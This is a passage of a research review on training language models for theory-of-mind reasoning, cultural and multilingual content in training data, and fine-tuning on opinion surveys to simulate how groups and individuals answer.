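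Wu and colleagues rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer. One language model checked that the reasoning went from social cues to mental states to goals before reaching an answer, another scored whether it fitted the story, and a formula penalized repetition and excessive length. For the 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding only correct answers produced most of the improvement, bringing its average score to 74%. The extra rewards mattered more for the 4-billion-parameter model, raising its average from 68% to 73%. Rewarding answers alone lowered the smaller model's score on Hi-ToM from 56% to 53%. The choice of questions may therefore matter more than the reward, at least for the larger model.

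### Which conclusions hold only for small models

*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest in these training experiments, to write a short if-then rule before answering. In one story, a colleague secretly replaces the oat milk in a barista's jug with almond milk. A suitable rule is that if the barista believes the jug contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. With such rules the model scored 68% on Hi-ToM, compared with 56% when it reasoned freely. But the training and test questions came from the same four benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model transfers better to new ones. The reward also didn't measure whether the rule was true or whether the model used it.

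Sarangi and Salam's finding that training doesn't transfer therefore covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and three flawed datasets. Researchers have seen written reasoning disappear in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and this too may depend on the data. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 83% on OpenToM when it learned to reason before answering and 60% when it learned to answer directly. But a rule that answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions is available to a model of any size. Nobody has tested whether a much larger model would learn the rule just as readily, or would already track beliefs well enough to have little use for it.

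The evidence on large models comes from tests of existing models. De Haan and colleagues gave standard psychological tests to GPT-5, Claude and other models trained to reason at length. They also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the published ones might have been in the training data. The reasoning models did better on the altered stories than other models. De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning training made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but did not give them a new way of reasoning about minds. The models they compared also differ in size and training data, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

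## Adding languages and cultural content to the training data

A question about what Danes think of abortion, unlike a false-belief story, doesn't contain the information needed to answer it, so a model must have learned the answer, or something related, from its training text. The obvious way to add viewpoints is to train on more languages, since Danes writing for other Danes may say things that rarely appear in English. *MAKIEval* (2025) gives a version of this hypothesis, that text in a country's own language probably describes its culture in more varied and less stereotyped ways.

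There is modest evidence that models give more varied answers about a country when asked in its own language. They named an average of 26.5 different items per topic in that language, compared with 23.6 in other languages, and there were many exceptions. Plentiful text doesn't guarantee variety. In one set of 500 English answers about American books, 499 named *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

### Language skill and agreement with surveys

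If the hypothesis is right, models that are better at Danish should also be better at representing Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report the replies. The prompts were in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese and never named a country, because real users seldom state their nationality.

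GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each imagined reply as for or against. Rystrøm and colleagues then compared the share of replies in favor on each topic with the share of people in favor in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which cover representative samples of adults in 92 countries. Their alignment score is a rank correlation, so it is 1 if the model and the population rank the topics in the same order of popularity. Unlike Wasserstein distance, it ignores absolute levels, so a model that understated support for every topic by 20 points could still score 1.

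| Language | Gemma: alignment as language skill rises | OpenAI: alignment as language skill rises | Models closer to US values than to local ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Rises | Rises (p = 0.04) | 6 of 6 |
| Portuguese | Rises | No significant change (p = 0.10) | 0 of 6 |
| Danish | Rises | No significant change (p = 0.89) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | Rises | Falls (p = 0.004) | 5 of 6 |

The highest alignment scores were only about 0.4. A model's consistency, meaning how similar its answers were when the researchers repeated a topic, predicted alignment better than its language skill did. This is partly a statistical effect, because random variation in a model's answers weakens their correlation with anything, including the survey.

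Danish and Dutch were included to test which training stage shapes a model's values. Most Danish text comes from Denmark, while post-training is mostly in English, so answers close to Danish values would suggest that the values come from pretraining, and answers close to American values would suggest that they come from post-training. The results were mixed. People's answers also correlate strongly between the countries, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so it is hard to tell which country's values a model is reproducing.

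Each family has three models, so one odd result can change the direction of a trend. The study also doesn't vary the training text. A larger Gemma model is better at Danish, but also at most other things, including following the instruction to imagine a survey.

Other comparisons also suggest that a model can work in a language without representing its speakers' views. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that changing the language of a question changed models' moral judgments in six languages, but the values behind those judgments overlapped little with the speakers' values. According to *Computational Orientalism* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues tested six models built for Indian languages and found them no closer to Indian values than Western models were. The average American's survey answers matched Indian values better than any of the six models did.

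### Changing the text and measuring the opinions

A direct test is to train copies of one model on different text and compare the views they express. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, using Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese text. They continued pretraining copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained news articles scripted by the government. The second contained other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic and date. The third was a random sample of Chinese web pages from CulturaX, a large public training corpus, excluding documents of the first two kinds. They then gave each version the same kind of English post-training.

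All three sets made the model's answers to 144 questions about China more favorable to the government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. After 64,000 documents, the models also differed on whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on web pages still said it was, as the original model had. The one trained on unscripted state media described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

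This is good evidence that adding text changes the views a model expresses. The three sets were all in Chinese but changed the model's answers by different amounts, so the source of the text matters as well as its language. The experiment covers only one country and used an older model, although Waight and colleagues repeated it with Llama 3.1. It measures only how favorable the answers are to the government, and nobody checked whether the added text helped the model represent the range of opinion among Chinese people.

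The effect also spread to questions in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the training text. Removing text can have an effect too. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek filtered material reflecting specifically American views out of the training data for DeepSeek-V2, and that the model then scored lower on tests of agreement with American values.

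For some languages, much of the text that developers could add comes from media that governments run or fund. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched a large web corpus for pages from such media. These pages made up 17.8% of the Uyghur text and 7.8% of the Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. The shares are also high in Māori and Scottish Gaelic, but there all the state-funded pages come from editorially independent broadcasters. A developer who adds Belarusian text to the training data, however, adds a good deal of the Belarusian government's view and has less other text to balance it.

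Counting pages by outlet probably understates this influence, because other sites copy the articles. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX share long passages with state-coordinated media, as do up to 24% of those that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, or about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents. Li and colleagues found the same share by counting outlets in a different corpus.

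### Knowledge that stays in one language

A model might not need much text in every language if it could use what it learned in one language when answering in another. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*. They pretrained models in English, continued the training in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian, and checked cultural knowledge in both languages. Knowledge transferred from the low-resource languages (those with little available text) to English, but little transferred from English to them. The researchers suggest that knowledge transfers more easily when it appears more often in the training text, which would put rarely described viewpoints at a further disadvantage.

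*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) used a stricter control. It continued a model's pretraining in Persian after removing the text about chosen people and things, so any knowledge of them the model showed in Persian had to come from English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, not far above an empirical floor of 26%. Most of what it had learned in English was therefore unavailable in Persian. The study tested only facts, and opinions might transfer differently.

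Training a model on one language seems to help more with a grammatically similar language than with one from a similar culture. *MET* (2026) trained a small model on moral reasoning in one language at a time. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb last, raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in the other by 2.1 points. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, even though the two cultures share a Confucian tradition. Training on Korean itself raised the Korean score by 9.8 points. The differences between languages are small, but they suggest that text from a neighboring culture is a poor substitute for text from the culture itself.

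Developers often fill the gap by translating English training examples, which can make a model's answers less suited to local culture. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested several ways of bringing a model's languages closer together, using Google's Gemma 12B and six languages besides English. It measured shared academic knowledge with Global MMLU and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different places. The researchers removed place names from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the place from the language, for example that a Greek speaker asking for the emergency number wants the Greek one.

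Every method raised the average score on shared knowledge and lowered the average score on local knowledge. Training on pairs of English and translated answers raised the shared-knowledge score by 1.9 points and lowered the local-knowledge score by 3.4. Plain fine-tuning on translated conversations raised the shared-knowledge score by 0.9 points and lowered the local-knowledge score the least. These changes are measured against the model before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning of any kind might account for some of the loss. But one method, which involved no training and only shifted the model's internal activity toward its English pattern, also made the answers less local.

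### How much of the training data is cultural

Even if pretraining supplies varied viewpoints, the post-training that follows might give a model little practice in using them. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured the cultural content of data from each stage. They used Command A, Cohere's language model, to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, place and type of cultural content, and a separate program to identify each sample's language.

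| Dataset | Use | Languages | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 80 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 114 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences | 64 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training to reason | 32 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by a community | 109 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Training on preferences, written by a community | 11 | 50.3% |
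| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 103 | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues write that preference data has less cultural content than instruction data, but their table shows more overall. It has less in seven of eleven subject areas. Both can be true because 42% of the instruction data is mathematics, compared with 4% of the preference data. If $w_s$ is the share of a dataset devoted to subject $s$, and $r_s$ is the share of that subject's samples with cultural content, the overall share is

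$$\sum_s w_s\, r_s$$

Combining the instruction data's $r_s$ with the preference data's $w_s$ gives about 20%, slightly more than the preference data's actual share. With the pretraining data's mix of subjects, the instruction data would reach only about 26%, far below 65%. The emphasis on mathematics therefore explains only part of the drop after pretraining.

The method may explain some of the rest. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the pretraining data but only the user's prompts from the later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention something local than a one-line question. They also took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so the 65% comes from a sample far more multilingual than the corpus. Comparing collections of prompts is fairer. Cultural content appears in 24% of the prompts people send to chatbots, twice the share in the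 instruction data and about thirty times the share in the reasoning data.

Cultural content is also much broader than viewpoints. The tagging rules count working out the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees as cultural, along with translating a book from Russian to Korean. The most common cultural tags were for facts and general references, not attitudes or values. The funnel shows how often the data gives a model an opportunity to learn about a place, not how many of that place's opinions the data contains.

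People disagree about these tags as well. Three native speakers of each of seven languages or scripts tagged 100 prompts. Sahu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For the cultural tags, alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between Command A and the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi.

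These figures measure agreement on which of seven tags to choose, so people may agree more often on whether a prompt is cultural. Tagging errors can't easily explain a difference as large as the one between 65% and under 1%, but they might explain the difference between 12% and 18%.

### More languages bring more places

Sahu and colleagues also added the languages in each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of places mentioned kept rising, but the share of cultural content soon leveled off. The number of languages in a dataset is a poor guide to its share of cultural content. In the table above, Dolci Instruct has 114 languages and 12% cultural content, while PRISM, which is mostly in English, has 11 languages and 50% cultural content.

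Adding a language also tends to add cultural content that is mostly about one place. In CulturaX, 73% of the cultural samples in Amharic that name a place are about Ethiopia, and 74% of those in Portuguese are about Brazil, compared with 11% about Portugal. The English samples are more spread out, with 18% about the United States and 8% about India. Translation alone does not add this variety, because a mathematics problem about an American shop is still about an American shop when translated into Amharic.

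The source of the prompts seems to matter more. Volunteers around the world wrote Aya's prompts in their own languages, and 68% have cultural content. Sahu and colleagues tagged only the prompts in both datasets, so the contrast with Dolci Instruct is fair. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and similarly concluded that multilingual ability is necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence, and that involving native speakers tends to improve results. None of these comparisons shows that training on Aya makes a model better at representing the people who wrote it.

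### Training with cultural tags

Sahu and colleagues then used the tags to train Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated 50,000 of Dolci's English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million samples. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the finished chat model on only the 15% of samples with cultural content. In the second, they trained the base model on all the samples, with and without the tags.

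The researchers placed the tags between the prompt and the answer. They left them off half of the prompts and dropped about half of the individual tags at random, so the model often had to infer the missing ones.

| Test | Finished model | After cultural fine-tuning | Base model trained without tags | Base model trained with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette in different countries) | 70.8% | 71.0% | 65.4% | 73.4% |
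| BLEnD (everyday life) | 32.8% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 67.0% | 67.0% | 41.3% | 47.3% |
| Global MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53.5% | 51.9% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 55.1% |

Fine-tuning on the cultural samples alone barely improved scores on the cultural tests and lowered the mathematics score by five points. Training with tags did better, but its eight-point gain on NormAd came from questions in many languages that the model answered directly. When the model reasoned step by step first, the tags lowered its score from 68.6% to 64.7%. Each result comes from a single training run.

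The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the cultural tags, since the model saw tags for subject, task, place and language too. The tagging instructions included sample prompts from NormAd and BBQ, the two cultural tests on which the score rose, but apparently none from BLEnD, where it fell. The tags may therefore suit NormAd and BBQ particularly well.

Sahu and colleagues did not hold out any culture, so the experiment can't show whether tags help a model represent a place missing from its training data. The tags could only make existing knowledge easier to use, and the model had very little knowledge of some places. On BLEnD questions in local languages, the model trained with tags scored 60% for the United States and 8% for Ethiopia.

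In a rough test of adding languages, also in the appendix, the researchers trained a version of the model on English prompts alone. It scored 31.1% on BLEnD questions in English, compared with 35.9% for the version trained on the translated prompts. But two of the largest gains were for the United States (from 49% to 59%) and Britain (from 45% to 54%), and the score for the Indian state of Assam fell. Translated prompts can hardly have taught the model about Britain, so they seem to have made it better at answering questions in general.

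## Training on opinion surveys from many groups and countries

Opinion surveys show how many people hold each opinion, which text with cultural content rarely does. Pollsters ask many people the same question and count the answers by country, religion, income or party. Researchers train models on these answers to simulate how a person or group of a given description might respond. Such a model could help them test a questionnaire before paying for real interviews, or estimate views on a question nobody has asked yet.

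### Learning how a group's answers divide

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with answers from 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Muslims and low-income people. They trained models on 3,229 of the questions, all from a Pew Research Center survey panel.

The model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, then assigns a probability to each option. If $p_a$ is the share of the group that chose option $a$ and $q_a$ is the model's probability for it, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

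$$D = \sum_a p_a \log_2 \frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

Suppose half of a group answers "very likely" and half "very unlikely". A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0. The divergence rises to 0.74 if the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 2.33 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The penalty is large when a model gives a very low probability to an answer that many people chose.

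Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from other Pew surveys, some on new topics such as guns. They also used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

| Model | Pew, best baseline | Pew, after training | General Social Survey, best baseline | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
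| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

(Figures are Wasserstein distances from the real answers, averaged over the 22 groups. The best baseline is the best result without SubPOP training.)

The paper reports reductions of 32 to 46% on the Pew questions and 39 to 42% on the General Social Survey. The averages in the table are slightly lower, at 32 to 40% and 34 to 42%. Either way the improvement is large, and it carries over to another institution's questions. About 0.03 of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because two samples of real people from the same group differ by that much.

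But before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B predicted answers to the Pew questions hardly better than giving every option the same probability, which would score 0.178. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To check, Suh and colleagues compared the predictions for each education group with the real answers of the other education groups. The more the groups differed in schooling, the further the fine-tuned model's predictions were from the other group's answers, much as the real groups' answers diverge. The model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning, so the training did teach it to use the description of the group.

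### Groups left out of training

SubPOP's training data has no age groups, so Suh and colleagues could test whether the model had learned to predict the answers of groups it had no training examples for. They measured how much of the avoidable error training removed. For people aged 18 to 29, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 and the unavoidable part was 0.023, which gives

$$\frac{0.185 - 0.096}{0.185 - 0.023} \approx 55\%$$

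For Llama 2 7B on the Pew questions, the average was 44.7% for the four new age groups and 43.1% for the other new groups, compared with 46.7% for the groups in the training data. The questions were also new to the model.

This test is easier than it sounds. The training data omits the label "aged 18 to 29" but includes young people's answers under their party, religion or region. Some of the other new groups, such as "very conservative" people, closely resemble groups in the training data, and all the groups are American.

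A model trained on SubPOP did badly on a harder test. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on SubPOP and tested it on 687 demographic groups from five countries in the World Values Survey. The differences it predicted between groups were typically 0.56 times as large as the real ones before training and 0.26 times as large afterward. The model was also poor at predicting which groups resembled one another, both before and after training (median scores of 0.06 and 0.03, where 1 is perfect). This was one small model, and the survey and its groups were defined differently from SubPOP's, but the result suggests that learning how American groups differ may be little help with groups elsewhere.

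### Two groups with the same average

Dispersion retention is the spread of a model's simulated answers divided by the spread of people's answers. Suppose people in two ports rate a new harbour tax from 1 to 10. In the first port, half answer 5 and half answer 7. In the second, half answer 2 and half answer 10. Both ports average 6, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. A model that answers 5 half the time and 7 half the time for both ports gets both averages right, but its dispersion retention is 1 for the first port and 0.25 for the second. A value above 1 means that the simulated answers vary too much. The ratio doesn't measure whether the model matches views to the right people, so a model that swapped every 2 and 10 in the second port would still score 1.

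In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei measured accuracy and dispersion retention on the World Values Survey in twelve countries. Ziaei gave the models a description of one respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values, and had them give that person's answer as a single number. Ziaei fine-tuned models on 15 questions and tested them on six others, including ones about confidence in the government and whether homosexuality is justifiable. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs.

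The study trains on data from all twelve countries and holds out only questions for testing. Two of the held-out questions are also used to calculate the value scores in the descriptions, so the prompts partly reveal their answers. Excluding these two questions doesn't change the main pattern.

Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through an openly published series of post-training stages called Tulu 3, then added survey fine-tuning.

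| Version | Exact answers right | Wasserstein distance | Retention, all countries | Retention, five Western countries | Retention, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
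| Preference-trained version plus surveys | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

(The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.)

Most of the loss came before any survey training, when instruction tuning halved the spread of answers and raised accuracy by less than one point. Instruction tuning also opened a gap between Western countries and the rest that the base model didn't have. The small share of cultural content in instruction data might contribute to this gap, but Ziaei did not measure how well the training data covered each country. The base model wasn't ideal either, since its answers varied more than people's do. It also received a plainer prompt than the chat versions, which could account for some of the change.

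The version with survey training was the most accurate of the 16 models in the study. It scored 5.3 points higher than the very crude rule of always giving the most common answer to each question, which would score 52.6%, about the same as GPT-4o. Giving each country's most common answer would score 63.2%, with no variation in answers within a country, but that figure is inflated because Ziaei calculated the most common answers from the test data.

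The survey-trained model's retention was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.87 for Britain. Yet it got more answers right for Nigeria (60.9%) than for Britain (53.5%), so someone who looked only at accuracy would think it represented Nigerians better. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. That is the most common answer overall, but Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never".

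### Why better guesses can have less variety

A short description leaves much about a person unknown. Suppose 60% of people who fit a description answer 1 to a survey question and 40% answer 4. A model that always answers 1 is right 60% of the time, while a model that gives the two answers as often as people do is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, because it often predicts 4 for someone who answered 1. Fine-tuning for accuracy on individuals therefore favors dropping the less common answer.

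If a chat model's most common answers differ from those typical in a country, moving them toward the typical ones can also bring the whole distribution closer to the real one, even as the rarer answers disappear. Survey training lowered the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55 in this way. But the base model's distance was already 0.52, so the training only reversed most of the increase caused by post-training.

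A model that makes one best guess per description inevitably narrows the spread of answers somewhat. Ziaei estimates that predicting the average answer of people with the same description would retain 0.31 of the spread, both on average and in Nigeria. The survey-trained model fell well below that for Nigeria, so it missed differences that the descriptions could have predicted. But a model that aims for exact matches can fall below this level because the most common answer may be the same for every description.

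The training method probably made the narrowing worse. It came from SocSci210, a dataset that Kolluri and colleagues built from 2.9 million responses to 210 social science experiments. Ziaei reports that their strongest model's predictions for new experiments were 26% closer to the real distributions of answers than those of the model they started from. (Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, instead describe the 26% as an improvement over GPT-4o.)

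The method uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Ziaei took each respondent's own answer as the preferred one and a different respondent's answer as the rejected one. A setting called $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If 60% of the pairs prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B to A, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A over B by

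$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Ziaei set $\beta$ to 0.05. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, training to the optimum with that setting would multiply the model's odds of giving the majority answer by about 3,300. A single pass through the data would stop far short of that, but it still pushes the model toward near-certainty.

Reinforcement learning didn't restore the variety. Ziaei rewarded a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, according to how common each of its answers was among real people in that country. Retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21, because always giving the most common answer maximizes this reward.

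### Trying to put the variety back

Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 barely helped the most accurate model, changing only 3.7% of its answers and raising retention from 0.50 to 0.51. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it gives each answer as often as its own probabilities imply. A model that gives one answer a probability of 97% will therefore still produce that answer 97% of the time at a temperature of 1. Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1, which would add variety everywhere, including on questions where people agree.

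Ziaei also sent a random 5% of the questions to a Qwen 3.5 9B model that had not been trained on the surveys. Ziaei calls this model unaligned, although it is an ordinary chat model. On the test data reserved for this experiment, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

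Much of the recovered variety may be noise. Qwen alone was right only 39% of the time, and a few stray answers can greatly increase the spread. If a model answers 1 for all 100 people, changing five of those answers to 10 raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 2. That is almost exactly the standard deviation of Nigerians' real answers to the question about wife-beating, even though the five changed answers contain no information about Nigerians. The lower Wasserstein distance is better evidence that mixing helped, though the improvement is small.

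When Ziaei instead asked GPT-4o for the probability of each answer and then drew from those probabilities, retention on the wife-beating question rose from 0 to 1.02. So the model could predict that people would disagree, even though it gave the same answer every time it played an individual. But on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, its answers had twice the real spread.

### One person's answer or a whole group's

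SubPOP seems to show that survey training helps models represent groups, while Ziaei's results seem to show that it erases disagreement. The results differ partly because the models learned different tasks. SubPOP trains a model to predict how a group's answers are distributed, and the test uses all the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. Ziaei's models learned to predict one person's answer, and the main test counted only their top choice.

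Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only the most common answer in each group. On the Pew questions, its predictions were then 0.163 from the groups' actual distributions of answers, barely better than the untrained model's 0.173. Training on the full distribution reduced the distance to 0.106. An older method, Modular Pluralism, shows the same conflict between predicting the most common answer and matching the full distribution. It cut the error in predicting that answer from 73% to 56%, but its distance from the full distribution was 0.285, worse than giving every option equal probability.

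But training on single answers doesn't have to erase disagreement. Suh and colleagues also trained the model on many copies of each question, each paired with one answer, so that every answer appeared about as often as people had given it. The distance was 0.107 to 0.110, almost as good as with the full distribution. This fits Ziaei's finding that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on individual answers lowered the retention of Qwen 3.5 9B only from 0.73 to 0.68, while preference training lowered it to 0.62. The loss of disagreement seems to come mostly from training methods that favor the winning answer and from keeping only a model's top choice.

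The starting models also differed. SubPOP's main results use base models, while Ziaei's survey training began with chat models, whose answers post-training had already narrowed. But the starting model matters less if the training target is right. Llama 2's chat version began with a distance of 0.308 on the Pew questions because it put most of its probability on a single letter. SubPOP training reduced the distance to 0.109, almost level with the base version. On the General Social Survey questions, the chat version remained worse than the base version, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

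The two studies also differ in their populations and measures. Suh and colleagues studied American groups and didn't report dispersion retention, so their models may have lost some spread that the Wasserstein distance doesn't reveal. Ziaei's worst results come from countries that SubPOP doesn't cover, and from individuals described in more detail than SubPOP's groups. Both studies found that survey training brings a model's answers closer to people's on the measure they share. Nobody has yet trained a model on full distributions from many countries and measured how much disagreement it predicts in countries left out of training.

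### Comparisons with simple statistics

A simulated respondent is useful only if it gives researchers more information than a simpler method would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four prompted models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic description. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only matched the table, while a simple regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

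The models also exaggerated how much people's answers depend on their group. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. This is compatible with Ziaei's finding, because group membership explains a larger share of the variation when a model understates disagreement within groups. Suppose the variance in real answers is 0.1 between parties and 0.9 within them. If a model keeps each party's average but cuts the variance within parties to 0.1, the share explained by party rises from 10% to 50%.

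That can't be the whole explanation, since the models also exaggerated the gaps between groups. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the typical gap between the most and least supportive groups was more than twice the real one. Da Silva and colleagues more often found that models understated differences between groups. The models always understated differences in happiness and political position, and overstated differences only for some questions about religious attendance and trust. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the question and on how researchers obtain the answers.

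They also tried a baseline that ignores demographics and predicts the survey's overall distribution for every group. This baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests. The models tested included fine-tuned versions and one recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. So a model can appear to represent hundreds of groups fairly well by staying close to the overall average.

Other comparisons from 2026 gave similar results. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models on a combined measure of realism. The best reached 0.81, while a statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers reached 0.82. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), simulated answers may help rank countries on some topics, but not predict individuals or the disagreement within a country.

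*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) is a partial exception. On a Mandarin-language survey, the best language model predicted 52.1% of answers correctly without any training examples from that population, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common answer and 58% for a model trained on real answers. The language models also kept more of the variety in people's answers (0.84 to 0.85) than a random forest, a standard statistical method (0.72). Loss of variety is therefore a general problem with predicting individuals' answers.

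Most of these baselines have the advantage of using real answers to the question being tested, which don't exist for a question nobody has asked. A fairer baseline would use answers to similar questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared language models with baselines that predict answers from how similar the questions' wording is. The language models generally did better, although the baselines matched them in one case, with 20% of the responses known. Suh and colleagues didn't compare their models with a baseline of this kind, so it isn't clear how much of SubPOP's success on new questions required more than recognizing related ones.

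### When a group is small

Simulated respondents would be most valuable for small groups, because surveys reach so few of their members. Statisticians already have a method for this, called partial pooling, which combines a group's own answers with what the rest of the sample suggests. In a simple version, if $n$ members of a group have an average answer of $\bar{y}$ and the rest of the sample suggests $m$, the estimate is

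$$\frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar{y} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,m$$

where $k$ depends on how much groups tend to differ. Suppose 80% of a group's respondents say yes, the rest of the sample suggests 50%, and $k$ is 15. With five respondents from the group, the estimate is 57.5%. With 150, it is about 77%, since the group's own answers now count for much more.

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compared a more elaborate version of this method with simulated respondents, following a preregistered plan. The data came from a Korean survey of about 8,700 people, divided by sex and age into 14 groups. With 100 real respondents, partial pooling was as accurate as simple averages from about 400. None of the planned ways of adding simulated answers reliably beat partial pooling. The questions were about using services such as YouTube and AI tools, not opinions,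 so the result may not fully apply to values.

Kim also hid one group at a time to test whether simulated answers help when a survey has missed a group altogether. When Kim used the simulated answers as a fixed starting estimate for the hidden group, the error never shrank, however many people from other groups Kim added. But the estimates for hidden groups improved when Kim later added the simulated answers to the partial pooling model as another predictor. Simulated answers from one language model improved the estimates at every sample size, while those from another did so only at the smallest. Kim had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. It suggests that language models contain some useful information about groups a survey has missed, provided that real answers from other groups are available to correct it.

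Fine-tuning on a small sample has been less dependable for minorities. Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 74 people from a Korean survey about Covid misinformation, then tested it on the other 1,392. They scored how well it reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The score was 0.85 overall but 0.40 for conservatives. The test included only 215 conservatives, so their true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.65. If the training sample had the same makeup, it included about 11 conservatives.

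Kim's simulation of Koreans included nobody younger than 19, because the public collection of invented personal profiles it used had none. The survey's teenage group covers ages 10 to 19, so 19-year-olds had to represent the whole group. The simulated answers matched those of real 19-year-olds far better than those of teenagers as a whole.

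## Training on many kinds of human disagreement

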